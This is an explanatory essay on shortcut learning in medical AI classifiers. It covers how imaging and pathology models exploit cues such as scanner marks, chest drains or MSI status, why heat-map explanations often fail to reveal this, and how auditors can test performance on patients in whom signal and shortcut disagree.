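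In health records, the traces left by a patient's care are usually orders or time stamps. The kidney model of D'Amour and colleagues could use the hour of a blood test as a shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of medical records in which hospital processes predicted death better than biological measurements did.

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could have the same weakness. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and start antibiotics. If the alert receives those orders as inputs, it can achieve a high AUC by flagging patients whose doctors have already acted. The discordant case is then a patient whose sepsis no one yet suspects, for whom an alert would be most useful.

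As with chest drains, external validation may not expose the problem, because doctors at other hospitals also treat suspected sepsis early.

### Biology that travels together

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at stained slices of tumour under a microscope. Choosing a treatment often requires a laboratory test for a biomarker, a molecular feature such as a gene mutation. Models that predict the biomarker from the slide could be faster and cheaper than the test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson et al., 2026) examines whether such models detect the biomarker itself or other features that tend to accompany it.

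University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. One shortcut involves BRAF, a gene that can drive cancer growth when mutated. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair lets short repeated stretches of DNA change length. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting MSI.

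Invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose 1,000 tumours divide up as follows:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| **MSI** | 75 | 75 |
| **No MSI** | 50 | 800 |

A model that detects only MSI finds 75 of the 125 mutations (60%) and correctly classifies 800 of the 875 tumours without a mutation (91%). Its AUC is the average of these two rates, about 0.76. But it gives the same score to all 150 tumours with MSI, and another single score to the 850 without it, so its AUC within each group is 0.5.

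Dawood and colleagues tested models within subgroups, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers, and found that accuracy fell substantially. Pathologists already record tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look. On some tasks, grade alone scored about 75%, compared with just over 80% for the models.

A model can score lower within a group for more than one reason. In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked whether the particular modelling methods caused the weak performance, since other researchers had reported robust results with models that accounted for several variables. A second referee suggested that differences between patient populations, or too few training cases in each subgroup, might explain it.

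The published abstract reports the same pattern across several modelling approaches, which partly answers the first referee's objection. The second objection is harder to dismiss, but it concerns why the models failed to learn a signal specific to BRAF. Whatever the reason, a score that cannot separate BRAF-mutated from unmutated tumours with MSI is of little use to a doctor who already knows that a tumour has MSI.

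Whether MSI should count as a shortcut is disputable. Its link with BRAF mutations comes from the tumours, not from one hospital's equipment, so it should reappear in other hospitals, and doctors routinely use such associations. On this view, the model has learned something true about cancer and does not need correcting.

That view is reasonable if the model only decides which tumours the laboratory tests first. With the invented numbers, the laboratory would find 75 mutations by testing the 150 tumours with MSI, a yield of 50%, compared with 12.5% for tumours picked at random. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models can support triage or complementary decisions with caution, but should not replace molecular testing.

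The opposing view is that the model should detect what its output is reported to mean. If a report gives the result as "BRAF mutation" and a doctor chooses a drug based on it, detecting MSI is not good enough. In the invented example, the model would miss 50 patients with a mutation and flag 75 without one. These are the discordant cases, and the model gets all of them wrong, as the scanner-mark rule does. Kim Branson, who co-wrote the study, compares this approach to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

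A doctor who has the patient's MSI result may also count the same evidence twice, by treating the model's BRAF score as additional information when it only repeats that result. Badgeley and colleagues measured a similar effect with hip fractures. Combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that accounted for their overlap reached 0.86. The loss was small, but a doctor who doesn't know what a score depends on can't correct for the overlap.

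The strength of a biological link can also vary between groups of patients. For example, the share of tumours with MSI that carry a BRAF mutation may differ, and the performance of a model that depends on this link will change with it. In the peer review file, a referee reports the authors' warning that performance may become erratic if the association between tumour grade and receptor status, another biomarker, weakens in different data.

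The two views conflict less once the target function is specified. MSI is legitimate evidence if the target is "belongs to a group in which BRAF mutations are common", but relying on it is a shortcut if the target is the mutation itself, even though the biological association is real. Similarly, a program that counts patients who have been treated for a collapsed lung may use the chest drain, but one that looks for undiagnosed cases may not. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the decision the model is meant to inform as well as on the cue's physical origin.

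It is unclear how much better a slide-based model could do. *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a 2006 study that linked BRAF mutations to distinctive features of colorectal cancer independently of MSI. If some of those features are visible on a slide, a model trained on enough discordant tumours might learn to use them, but otherwise no training method can make the slide replace the laboratory test. One referee also asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction with 90% accuracy for a breast cancer receptor when a standard stain gives the answer directly.

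### Foundation models and vision-language models

A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut encoded in such a network can spread to every task built on it. There is some evidence that larger-scale pretraining does not solve the problem in pathology. In their reply to the referees, Dawood and colleagues cite an analysis with foundation-model features as one reason for concluding that slide-based prediction cannot replace molecular tests.

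Vision-language models take an image and a written question, so the wording of the question is another possible shortcut. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, gave seven such models yes-or-no questions from three medical benchmarks. They repeated each question without the image, with a black image and with a random image from the same benchmark. The table shows averages over all models and benchmarks.

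| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | 100% |
| No image | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that about 60% of answers stayed the same without the right image. This is less striking given that two unrelated series of answers, each about half "yes", would agree about 50% of the time. Accuracy also fell to only slightly above 50% without the right image, so most of the models' above-chance accuracy depended on it. The confidence figures are more worrying, because the models were more confident with the wrong patient's image than with the right one. High confidence therefore did not indicate that an answer came from the patient's own scan.

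Most of the seven models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The test shows whether a model needs the image but not which part it uses. A model that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them would lose accuracy when the image was removed, just as a sound model would.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that average accuracy can conceal a model's failure on a single finding. Because the NIH collection's labels include collapsed lungs that had already been treated, the researchers repeated their main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. An average over many findings could also hide a shortcut that affects only one of them, although failure on one finding is not in itself evidence of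 a shortcut.

### How close the cases come to exact coincidence

The studies report different measures, so the comparison is only rough. The third column shows how well the cue alone matched or predicted the label.

| Task | Cue | Strength of the link | Result where the cue helped | Result where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Source of the image | Exact | High | About half of the performance lost |
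| Hip fracture | Hospital variables | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.52 after matching on patient variables too |
| Pneumonia | Hospital | AUC 0.861 | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | Present in 80% of positive images | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.77 |
| Tumour biomarkers | Grade | About 75% on some tasks | Just over 80% | Substantially lower within subgroups |
| Abnormal arm X-ray | Text labels | AUC 0.638 | AUC 0.844 | AUC 0.857 with the text covered |

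Only the covid-19 data had no discordant cases. They still differ from the scanner example, because an infected patient's X-ray may show no sign of covid-19. The image's source therefore predicted the label better than any real sign could, so the problem is at least partly structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. None of these examples is known to combine a perfect signal with a perfect shortcut.

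A model can rely on a shortcut that is far from coinciding exactly with the signal, as the pneumonia data show. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. If "Mount Sinai" is treated as a cue for pneumonia, the cue disagreed with the label in about 19% of the images, more than 29,000 in all. Recognising the hospital still improved the network's ranking of the pooled patients.

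How often the shortcut and the disease occur together matters more for detection. One in five collapsed lungs had no drain, so a radiologist could find the weakness in the existing test set once someone recorded which patients had drains. The data for the covid-19 models had no comparable cases, so finding the weakness required images from elsewhere or edited copies of the existing images.

### What the published cases leave out

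We cannot tell from these studies how common shortcuts are in the products hospitals use, because most were published after researchers looked for a problem and found one. Few researchers published checks of models that turned out to be sound. Gale's hip-fracture network passed its test, but that result is known only because it was published alongside a failure.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes an audit of hundreds of covid-19 models by DeGrave and his colleagues. They built all the models themselves, as variations on one representative design, because developers usually published instructions instead of trained models. The audit is good evidence about a widely used approach, but it isn't a survey of hundreds of independent systems.

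Many of the models may never have affected a patient. DeGrave told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of the covid-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. Research models that never reached the clinic may well fail more often than products do, but a company that finds a shortcut in its own product has little incentive to publish it.

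The documented shortcuts are also biased towards cues that people can name. Auditors usually divide patients by recorded categories such as age, sex or scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses differences in the image signal that no one recorded. The inverted colours at Mount Sinai were one such difference. They were obvious to anyone who opened the files, but a slight difference in image processing might not be.

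Some shortcuts may not affect the usual performance figures. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and measured how networks responded. With chest X-rays, the AUC gave strong evidence that the networks used irrelevant regions. With eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the AUC gave no sign of a shortcut, but the paper warns that a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region.

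To estimate how often deployed products rely on shortcuts, auditors would need to sample those products, test each for the same cues, and publish the results whether or not they found anything.

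## What explanation methods reveal and miss

Auditors who suspect a shortcut often start with heat maps, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the covid-19 networks. They make maps for a sample of test images and look for highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. But the maps may fail to highlight a cue that the model relies on, or may highlight one that it doesn't use. To find out how often either happens, researchers plant shortcuts themselves so that they already know which cues the model relies on.

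### Planted cues

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a hard-to-see blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

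To find which networks relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that each network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three cues. The edited images are artificial discordant cases, so the researchers established the ground truth by changing the input, not by using an explanation.

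The study covered three types of explanation method. The first was attribution, using plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network). The second was a concept method called TCAV, which measured how strongly predictions depended on concepts the user defined in advance, such as a clinical sign or the tag. The third type ranked training cases by their influence on a prediction.

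The attribution maps showed the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Two random images score close to 0. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Images with the tag | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
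|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, clean network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The clean networks' scores are false alarms, because the maps highlighted a tag that those networks did not use. For the dog photographs, the two kinds of network were almost indistinguishable. With plain gradients, the clean network's maps even resembled the tag-only map more closely than the tag-reliant network's maps did.

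An auditor who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network's maps for such images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the problem. On hand X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75, so they differed little. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' own rule of thumb classes as weak. But an auditor usually has no clean network for comparison, and a difference between two maps would not point to a tag that appears in neither image.

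All the attribution methods had trouble detecting the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, its results did not distinguish the two kinds of network. Influence rankings responded to all three cues by placing more training images with the cue at the top of the list. However, an auditor can use this only by starting from a test image that contains the cue and knowing what to look for.

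The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. Among people who had no warning about shortcuts, each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, so they were more hesitant but did not reject the classifier. People shown influence rankings also gave the clean classifier a median rating of 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2.

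### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these similarity scores. The scores for heat maps, concepts and training cases have different units, so they can't be compared to find which type of explanation works best. It is also unclear what score a useless explanation would get. Cardozo and colleagues built an artificial method whose heat maps were pure noise, and it scored 0.965 on the comparison with the ideal map, where a perfect method scores 1.

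They instead trained a second classifier to do the auditor's job. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then used it to classify each explanation from the remaining 60 networks by the kind of network it came from. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. The noise maps scored 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

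The networks classified simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues.

| Explanation | First dataset (dSprites) | Second dataset (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps from integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training cases | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

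On the second dataset, the heat maps revealed that the networks had learned the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used to detect the shortcut.

The two studies are compatible, because one tested whether an auditor would notice the shortcut and the other tested whether the explanations contain any trace of it. The second classifier also had an advantage over auditors, because it learned from labelled examples of networks with the cue it had to detect. To build such a classifier, a hospital with one suspect model would have to guess the cue, plant it in training data, and train many networks with and without it. Even then, the classifier might respond to some other effect of the altered data on the networks.

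A given explanation method cannot distinguish some models from the target function. The function f built earlier has the same gradients as the target function for every development patient, so a classifier given only those gradients could not tell the two functions apart with better than 50% accuracy.

### Maps that follow the image

False alarms also matter for the best-known success of heat maps. In 2019, researchers reported that a heat map had exposed the reliance of a network classifying horses and cars on a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

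Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

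All five attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients, typically gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance, whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training, appeared at random, or been absent. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should have received far more importance in the networks for which it had predicted the animal. When the test image had no watermark, the same area received about the average. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had predicted the animal in training or appeared at random explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

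Much of this seems to come from the image itself, because a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The images were otherwise unchanged, and the networks classified them about as well, but for two of the five methods the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three training versions. One likely reason is that this method assigns little importance to pixels close to the baseline value, however much the network uses them.

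In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used lightness, a cue with no edges. They darkened half of a set of animal pictures and brightened half of a set of vehicle pictures. The resulting networks had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 once lightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied on it heavily. Yet with four of the five explanation methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in lightness only in networks that had learned to use them.

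The test used everyday photographs, one type of network and the methods' default settings. The watermark was also an imperfect cue, so the networks had reason to use the animal too, and perhaps we shouldn't expect a very large difference between the first two versions. That doesn't explain why the watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. For the scanner example, the result suggests that a bright mark in the corner of an X-ray could be highlighted on the map even when the classifier uses only severity.

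### A limit on complete and linear methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that no attribution method with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can avoid these failures in general. A method is complete if its shares add up to the patient's score minus the baseline score. If a model adds up separate functions of each input, a linear method gives each input the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

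The theorem concerns what happens to the score when one input moves within some range around the patient's value. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously over that range, and the baseline includes values outside it. A black image usually meets the second condition.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple bent-line functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

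To illustrate the proof, suppose that a model's score is the sum of a function of severity and a function h of the mark. Completeness and linearity together then fix the mark's share at h(patient's mark) − h(baseline mark). For a patient with a mark of 0.9 and a baseline of 0, this is h(0.9) − h(0), regardless of h's values between those points.

| Function h of the mark | Mark's share | Effect of weakening the mark from 0.9 to 0.8 |
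|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | None |
| 0 at marks of 0 and 0.9, but −0.5 at 0.8 | 0 | Score falls by 0.5 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.5 by a mark of 0.8, then stays level | 0.5 | None |
| 0 up to a mark of 0.8, then rises to 0.5 at 0.9 | 0.5 | Score falls by 0.5 |

A model with a share of 0 can therefore respond strongly near the patient, and a model with a share of 0.5 may not respond there at all. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rich model class always contains such pairs, whichever two behaviours an auditor wants to tell apart. For shortcuts, the two behaviours are ignoring the cue and responding to it by at least some chosen amount. If an auditor's rule uses only the attribution and has at least a 90% chance of flagging any model that responds to the cue, then it also has at least a 90% chance of flagging some model that ignores the cue, which is no better than flagging models at random.

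This result covers the worst case, and training does not produce arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tables of data and three image collections. They used each explanation method to judge whether moving one input by up to 10% of its range changed the output unusually much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, so they provide weaker evidence about a cue that covers many pixels, such as the scanner mark.

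The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. The researchers prove that gradients give the right answer if the change in the input is small enough. As the function f shows, this is little help with the scanner mark, because the patients for whom the classifier is dangerous differ greatly from the development patients.

The theorem applies to rules that use only an attribution, which reduces the model's behaviour to one number per input feature and mixes in its behaviour at the baseline. An auditor can avoid this limit by changing the input and running the model again, which directly measures how the change affects the score.

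The number of runs depends on how sharply the score can change, because a narrow dip might fall between two tested values. Suppose the score can change no faster than the input, and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in the score when one input moves by up to 5%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each randomly chosen value then has a 40% chance of exposing the response, so five values have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten pixels that vary independently, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed for a detection rate above 90%, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If the auditor already suspects the scanner mark, the whole mark can count as one input. For f, weakening a sick patient's mark from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single run is enough to expose its reliance on the mark.

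### Plausible maps at a new hospital

Hospitals could also use heat maps to catch individual errors, assuming that a doctor will distrust a prediction if the map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two common types of image model, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on the NIH chest X-rays. They tested both on further NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each X-ray.

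Between 47% and 66% of the findings the two models flagged were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a warning sign would have been useful. The researchers measured a map's plausibility by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image. They compared this with the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold. The table shows how well each measure ranked the convolutional network's correct flags above its wrong ones. The last column shows the effect of adding plausibility to an error detector based on confidence and calibrated at NIH.

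| Site | AUC of map plausibility | AUC of confidence | Change in the detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more plausible maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat a plausible map as a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, plausible maps were associated with correct answers, so the same adjustment made the detector worse. Recalibrating it with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction of the adjustment but did not clearly improve the detector.

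"Reversal" is a strong word for this change, since the relation at NIH was barely distinguishable from chance and the transformer didn't show the change. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change reflects the mix of findings at each site. Within single findings, the typical AUC of plausibility was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so the maps carried little information at either site. The practical difficulty remains because a hospital doesn't know in advance what mix of findings and errors it will have.

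The maps did poorly mainly because wrong flags looked as plausible as correct ones. The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest to about the same degree whether the flag was right or wrong. The maps were also imprecise. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists.

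The study looked for errors of any kind, and its measure of plausibility has the further problem that it can miss shortcuts. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs would produce maps that count as plausible. Confidence predicted errors better than plausibility did in this study, but it would not expose a shortcut either, because the function f classifies a sick patient with a weak mark as healthy almost as confidently as it does a healthy patient.

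### A faithful explanation of an accurate model

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an explanation that reported exactly what a model uses would not show that the model has captured the mechanism of the disease. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines the disease's mechanism, so even perfect results on both cannot establish that the model has captured it.

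The hardest case they describe for a clinician is a confound that holds in every population available for testing. They give patient positioning in the covid-19 data as a possible example. If disease and positioning coincide in all of these populations, external validation cannot distinguish a model that detects the disease from one that detects the positioning. Both models score the same in every population, just as the correct rule and the mark-only rule score the same at the first hospital.

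Testing the classifier on one patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would show whether it relies on the disease or the positioning. More data of the same kind would not include such a patient. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice that is in neither the validation record nor the explanation.

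The argument is sound, but the case is less damaging to explanations than it first appears. A faithful explanation would distinguish the two models by showing that one relies on positioning, which any radiologist knows is not a symptom. Oh and Jin accept that this kind of outside knowledge can identify the shortcut. They argue that the explanation presents positioning and lung damage in the same way, so someone still has to recognise which one is the shortcut. This is easy for a scanner mark but harder for a faint difference in image texture, which might be an effect of the disease or of the equipment.

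A model that relies on patient positioning makes no mistakes as long as ill patients are never positioned like healthy ones. But if a hospital starts positioning every patient the same way, such cases appear immediately, and the model's past accuracy is no evidence of how it will classify them.

Oh and Jin consider a model that gives the right answer for every possible input but uses a different mechanism from nature's. The difference in mechanism matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the disease from the model. It matters much less for a clinical classifier, because the aim is prediction and the model is right for every possible patient. Oh and Jin agree that reliability is enough for prediction.

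### Heat maps as leads

Explanations can still help an auditor decide what to test. In the covid-19 audit, the researchers used heat maps to find possible cues, such as the left-right markers, which they then confirmed by editing images. The maps narrowed a search that could otherwise have covered any part of the image. Oh and Jin also argue that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided that evidence from elsewhere supports it.

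A false lead, such as the text labels on the arm X-rays, does little harm if the auditor investigates it. A map without suspicious highlights is more dangerous because it gives the auditor nothing to investigate. The networks that relied on a blurred background could have produced such maps for every image in the test set.

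## Testing on patients in whom signal and shortcut disagree

An auditor who already suspects a cue can check without a heat map whether the classifier follows the cue or the disease. The auditor finds enough sick patients without the cue and well patients with it, the two discordant cells of the scanner table, and reports the classifier's performance on these patients separately.

### Performance in each of the four cells

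The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the candidate cue. The idea may come from a heat map, from a radiologist reviewing errors, or from someone who knows how the hospital assigns its scanners.
2. Record whether each test patient has the cue, without looking at the classifier's output. Scanner logs may already hold this information, but someone has to look at the X-ray to record a chest drain.
3. Cross the cue with the label, which stands in for the clinical variable, and count the patients in each cell.
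4. Keep the classifier's usual threshold. Compute sensitivity separately for sick patients with and without the cue, and specificity separately for well patients with and without it.

A classifier that relies on the cue will tend to have low sensitivity without it and low specificity with it. Suppose a hospital tests 10,000 patients, and the scanner mark almost coincides with the disease:

| | Strong mark | Weak or absent mark |
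|---|---|---|
| **Sick** | 1,900 | 100 |
| **Well** | 80 | 7,920 |

The mark-only rule has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 99% and an AUC of 0.97 on these patients. But it misses all 100 sick patients without a strong mark and wrongly flags all 80 well patients with one.

The AUC hides this because it averages over pairs of one sick and one well patient, and in 94% of the pairs both patients are concordant. The rule ranks the well patient higher only when both are discordant, which happens in 100 × 80 = 8,000 of the 16 million pairs, or 0.05%. In the remaining pairs, exactly one patient is discordant and the scores tie, which counts as half.

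Computing a separate AUC for patients with and without the mark would expose the mark-only rule, whose AUC is 0.5 in both groups. But it can miss reliance on the mark in a classifier that uses both inputs. Take the evenly weighted score f = 0.5v + 0.5s and a group of patients whose mark is 0.1. Within this group, sicker patients always get higher scores, so the AUC is 1. However, the score exceeds 0.5 only if severity exceeds 0.9, so the classifier misses every sick patient with a severity between 0.5 and 0.9. The auditor therefore needs sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that doctors will use.

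Low sensitivity in sick patients without the mark makes the classifier unsafe for them, whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the mark. The hospital sends its sickest patients to the bedside scanner, so sick patients without a mark tend to have milder disease, which is harder for any classifier to detect. The auditor can compare patients of similar severity, or ask radiologists to read the same images. If the radiologists detect 90% of cases both with and without the mark, while the classifier detects 90% with it and 50% without it, milder disease probably doesn't explain the difference.

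Auditors who test many cues will also get false alarms. Twenty cues give 40 discordant cells, and at the usual 5% significance level about two will look bad by chance. Choosing the cues in advance and confirming any bad result on new patients both help.

### How many patients the test needs

The number of sick patients without the cue determines how precisely an auditor can estimate sensitivity in that cell. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

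n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the true sensitivity and d is the margin of error. The auditor doesn't know p, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 patients. If one patient in a hundred is sick and lacks the cue, as in the table above, the hospital has to gather about 9,600 patients to find them.

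| Margin of error | Sick patients without the cue | Patients to gather |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 96 | 9,600 |
| 5 points | 384 | 38,400 |

These totals are averages, so the hospital would need more patients, about 11,300, to have a 95% chance of finding at least 96 such patients. The average would rise to 32,000 if only 0.3% of patients were of this kind, and finding no discordant case among 1,000 patients doesn't rule out that rate.

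A typical test set is much smaller. With 1,000 patients, the cell would hold about ten. If the classifier found seven of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 35% to 93%, so it could be failing seriously or performing well.

Detecting complete reliance on the mark takes far fewer patients than detecting partial reliance. If the classifier found 80% of sick patients without a mark, the chance of it missing five out of five would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five such patients, from about 500 gathered, would therefore be enough to expose a classifier that uses only the mark.

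Sensitivity is measured only on sick patients, so an auditor can also search several years of records for sick patients scanned on the ordinary machine, as long as the ones selected are typical of that group. Overall accuracy and AUC on this sample would not reflect the classifier's performance on the hospital's usual patients. The search will find no one if the hospital has sent every sick patient to the bedside scanner.

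### External validation as a substitute

Developers who can't find patients in whom signal and shortcut disagree at their own hospital often test the classifier at another one. This helps only if the new hospital has such patients. The second hospital in the earlier example had them, and the mark-only rule's accuracy fell to 68%. The rule would score perfectly again at a hospital that, like the first, reserved its bedside scanner for the sickest patients. Developers should find out how a new site assigns its scanners before they count it as a test.

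A drop in performance is also hard to interpret, because even a classifier that uses only signs of disease can do worse at a new hospital. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 90% at a hospital where 80% of the patients with the disease have severe cases, but 77.5% at one where only 30% do.

Poor labels can also lower measured performance at a new hospital. If 200 of 1,000 patients are sick but the hospital's records also label 40 well patients as sick, a perfect classifier will agree with only 200 of the 240 positive labels, an apparent sensitivity of 83%. Blurred or noisy images can lower performance too, by obscuring the disease. Reporting the new hospital's results separately for each of the four combinations of signal and shortcut helps to distinguish these explanations, because if the classifier relies on a shortcut, its errors should be concentrated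 among patients in whom the two disagree.

Discordant patients can come from the same hospital as the development data. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) drew on breast MRI scans of more than 900 women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, all from a single institution. The task was to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. They set aside 150 patients at random for testing, then chose the training and validation slices so that the label coincided exactly with another attribute. In one version, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. In another, the slices with tumours faced up and the others faced down.

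They trained two common types of image model on each version. The table gives accuracy on the validation slices, where signal and shortcut always coincided, and on the test slices, where they did not.

| Attribute that coincided with the label | Convolutional network: validation | Convolutional network: test | Vision transformer: validation | Vision transformer: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% | 76% | 81% |
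| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

For field strength and orientation, Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. Validation accuracy always reached about 100% and test accuracy stayed at about 50%.

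Won and colleagues report that the field-strength models labelled all 1.5-tesla test images as showing a tumour and all 3-tesla test images as clear, so the models were not guessing. This rule is right for every concordant slice and wrong for every discordant one. If half the slices contain a tumour, its accuracy is 50% whatever the mix of scanners. Splitting the test results by field strength would show this pattern.

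A person looking at the images might never suspect field strength, because the researchers could not tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. But the hospital's records included it, so records may be as useful as images when auditors look for candidate cues.

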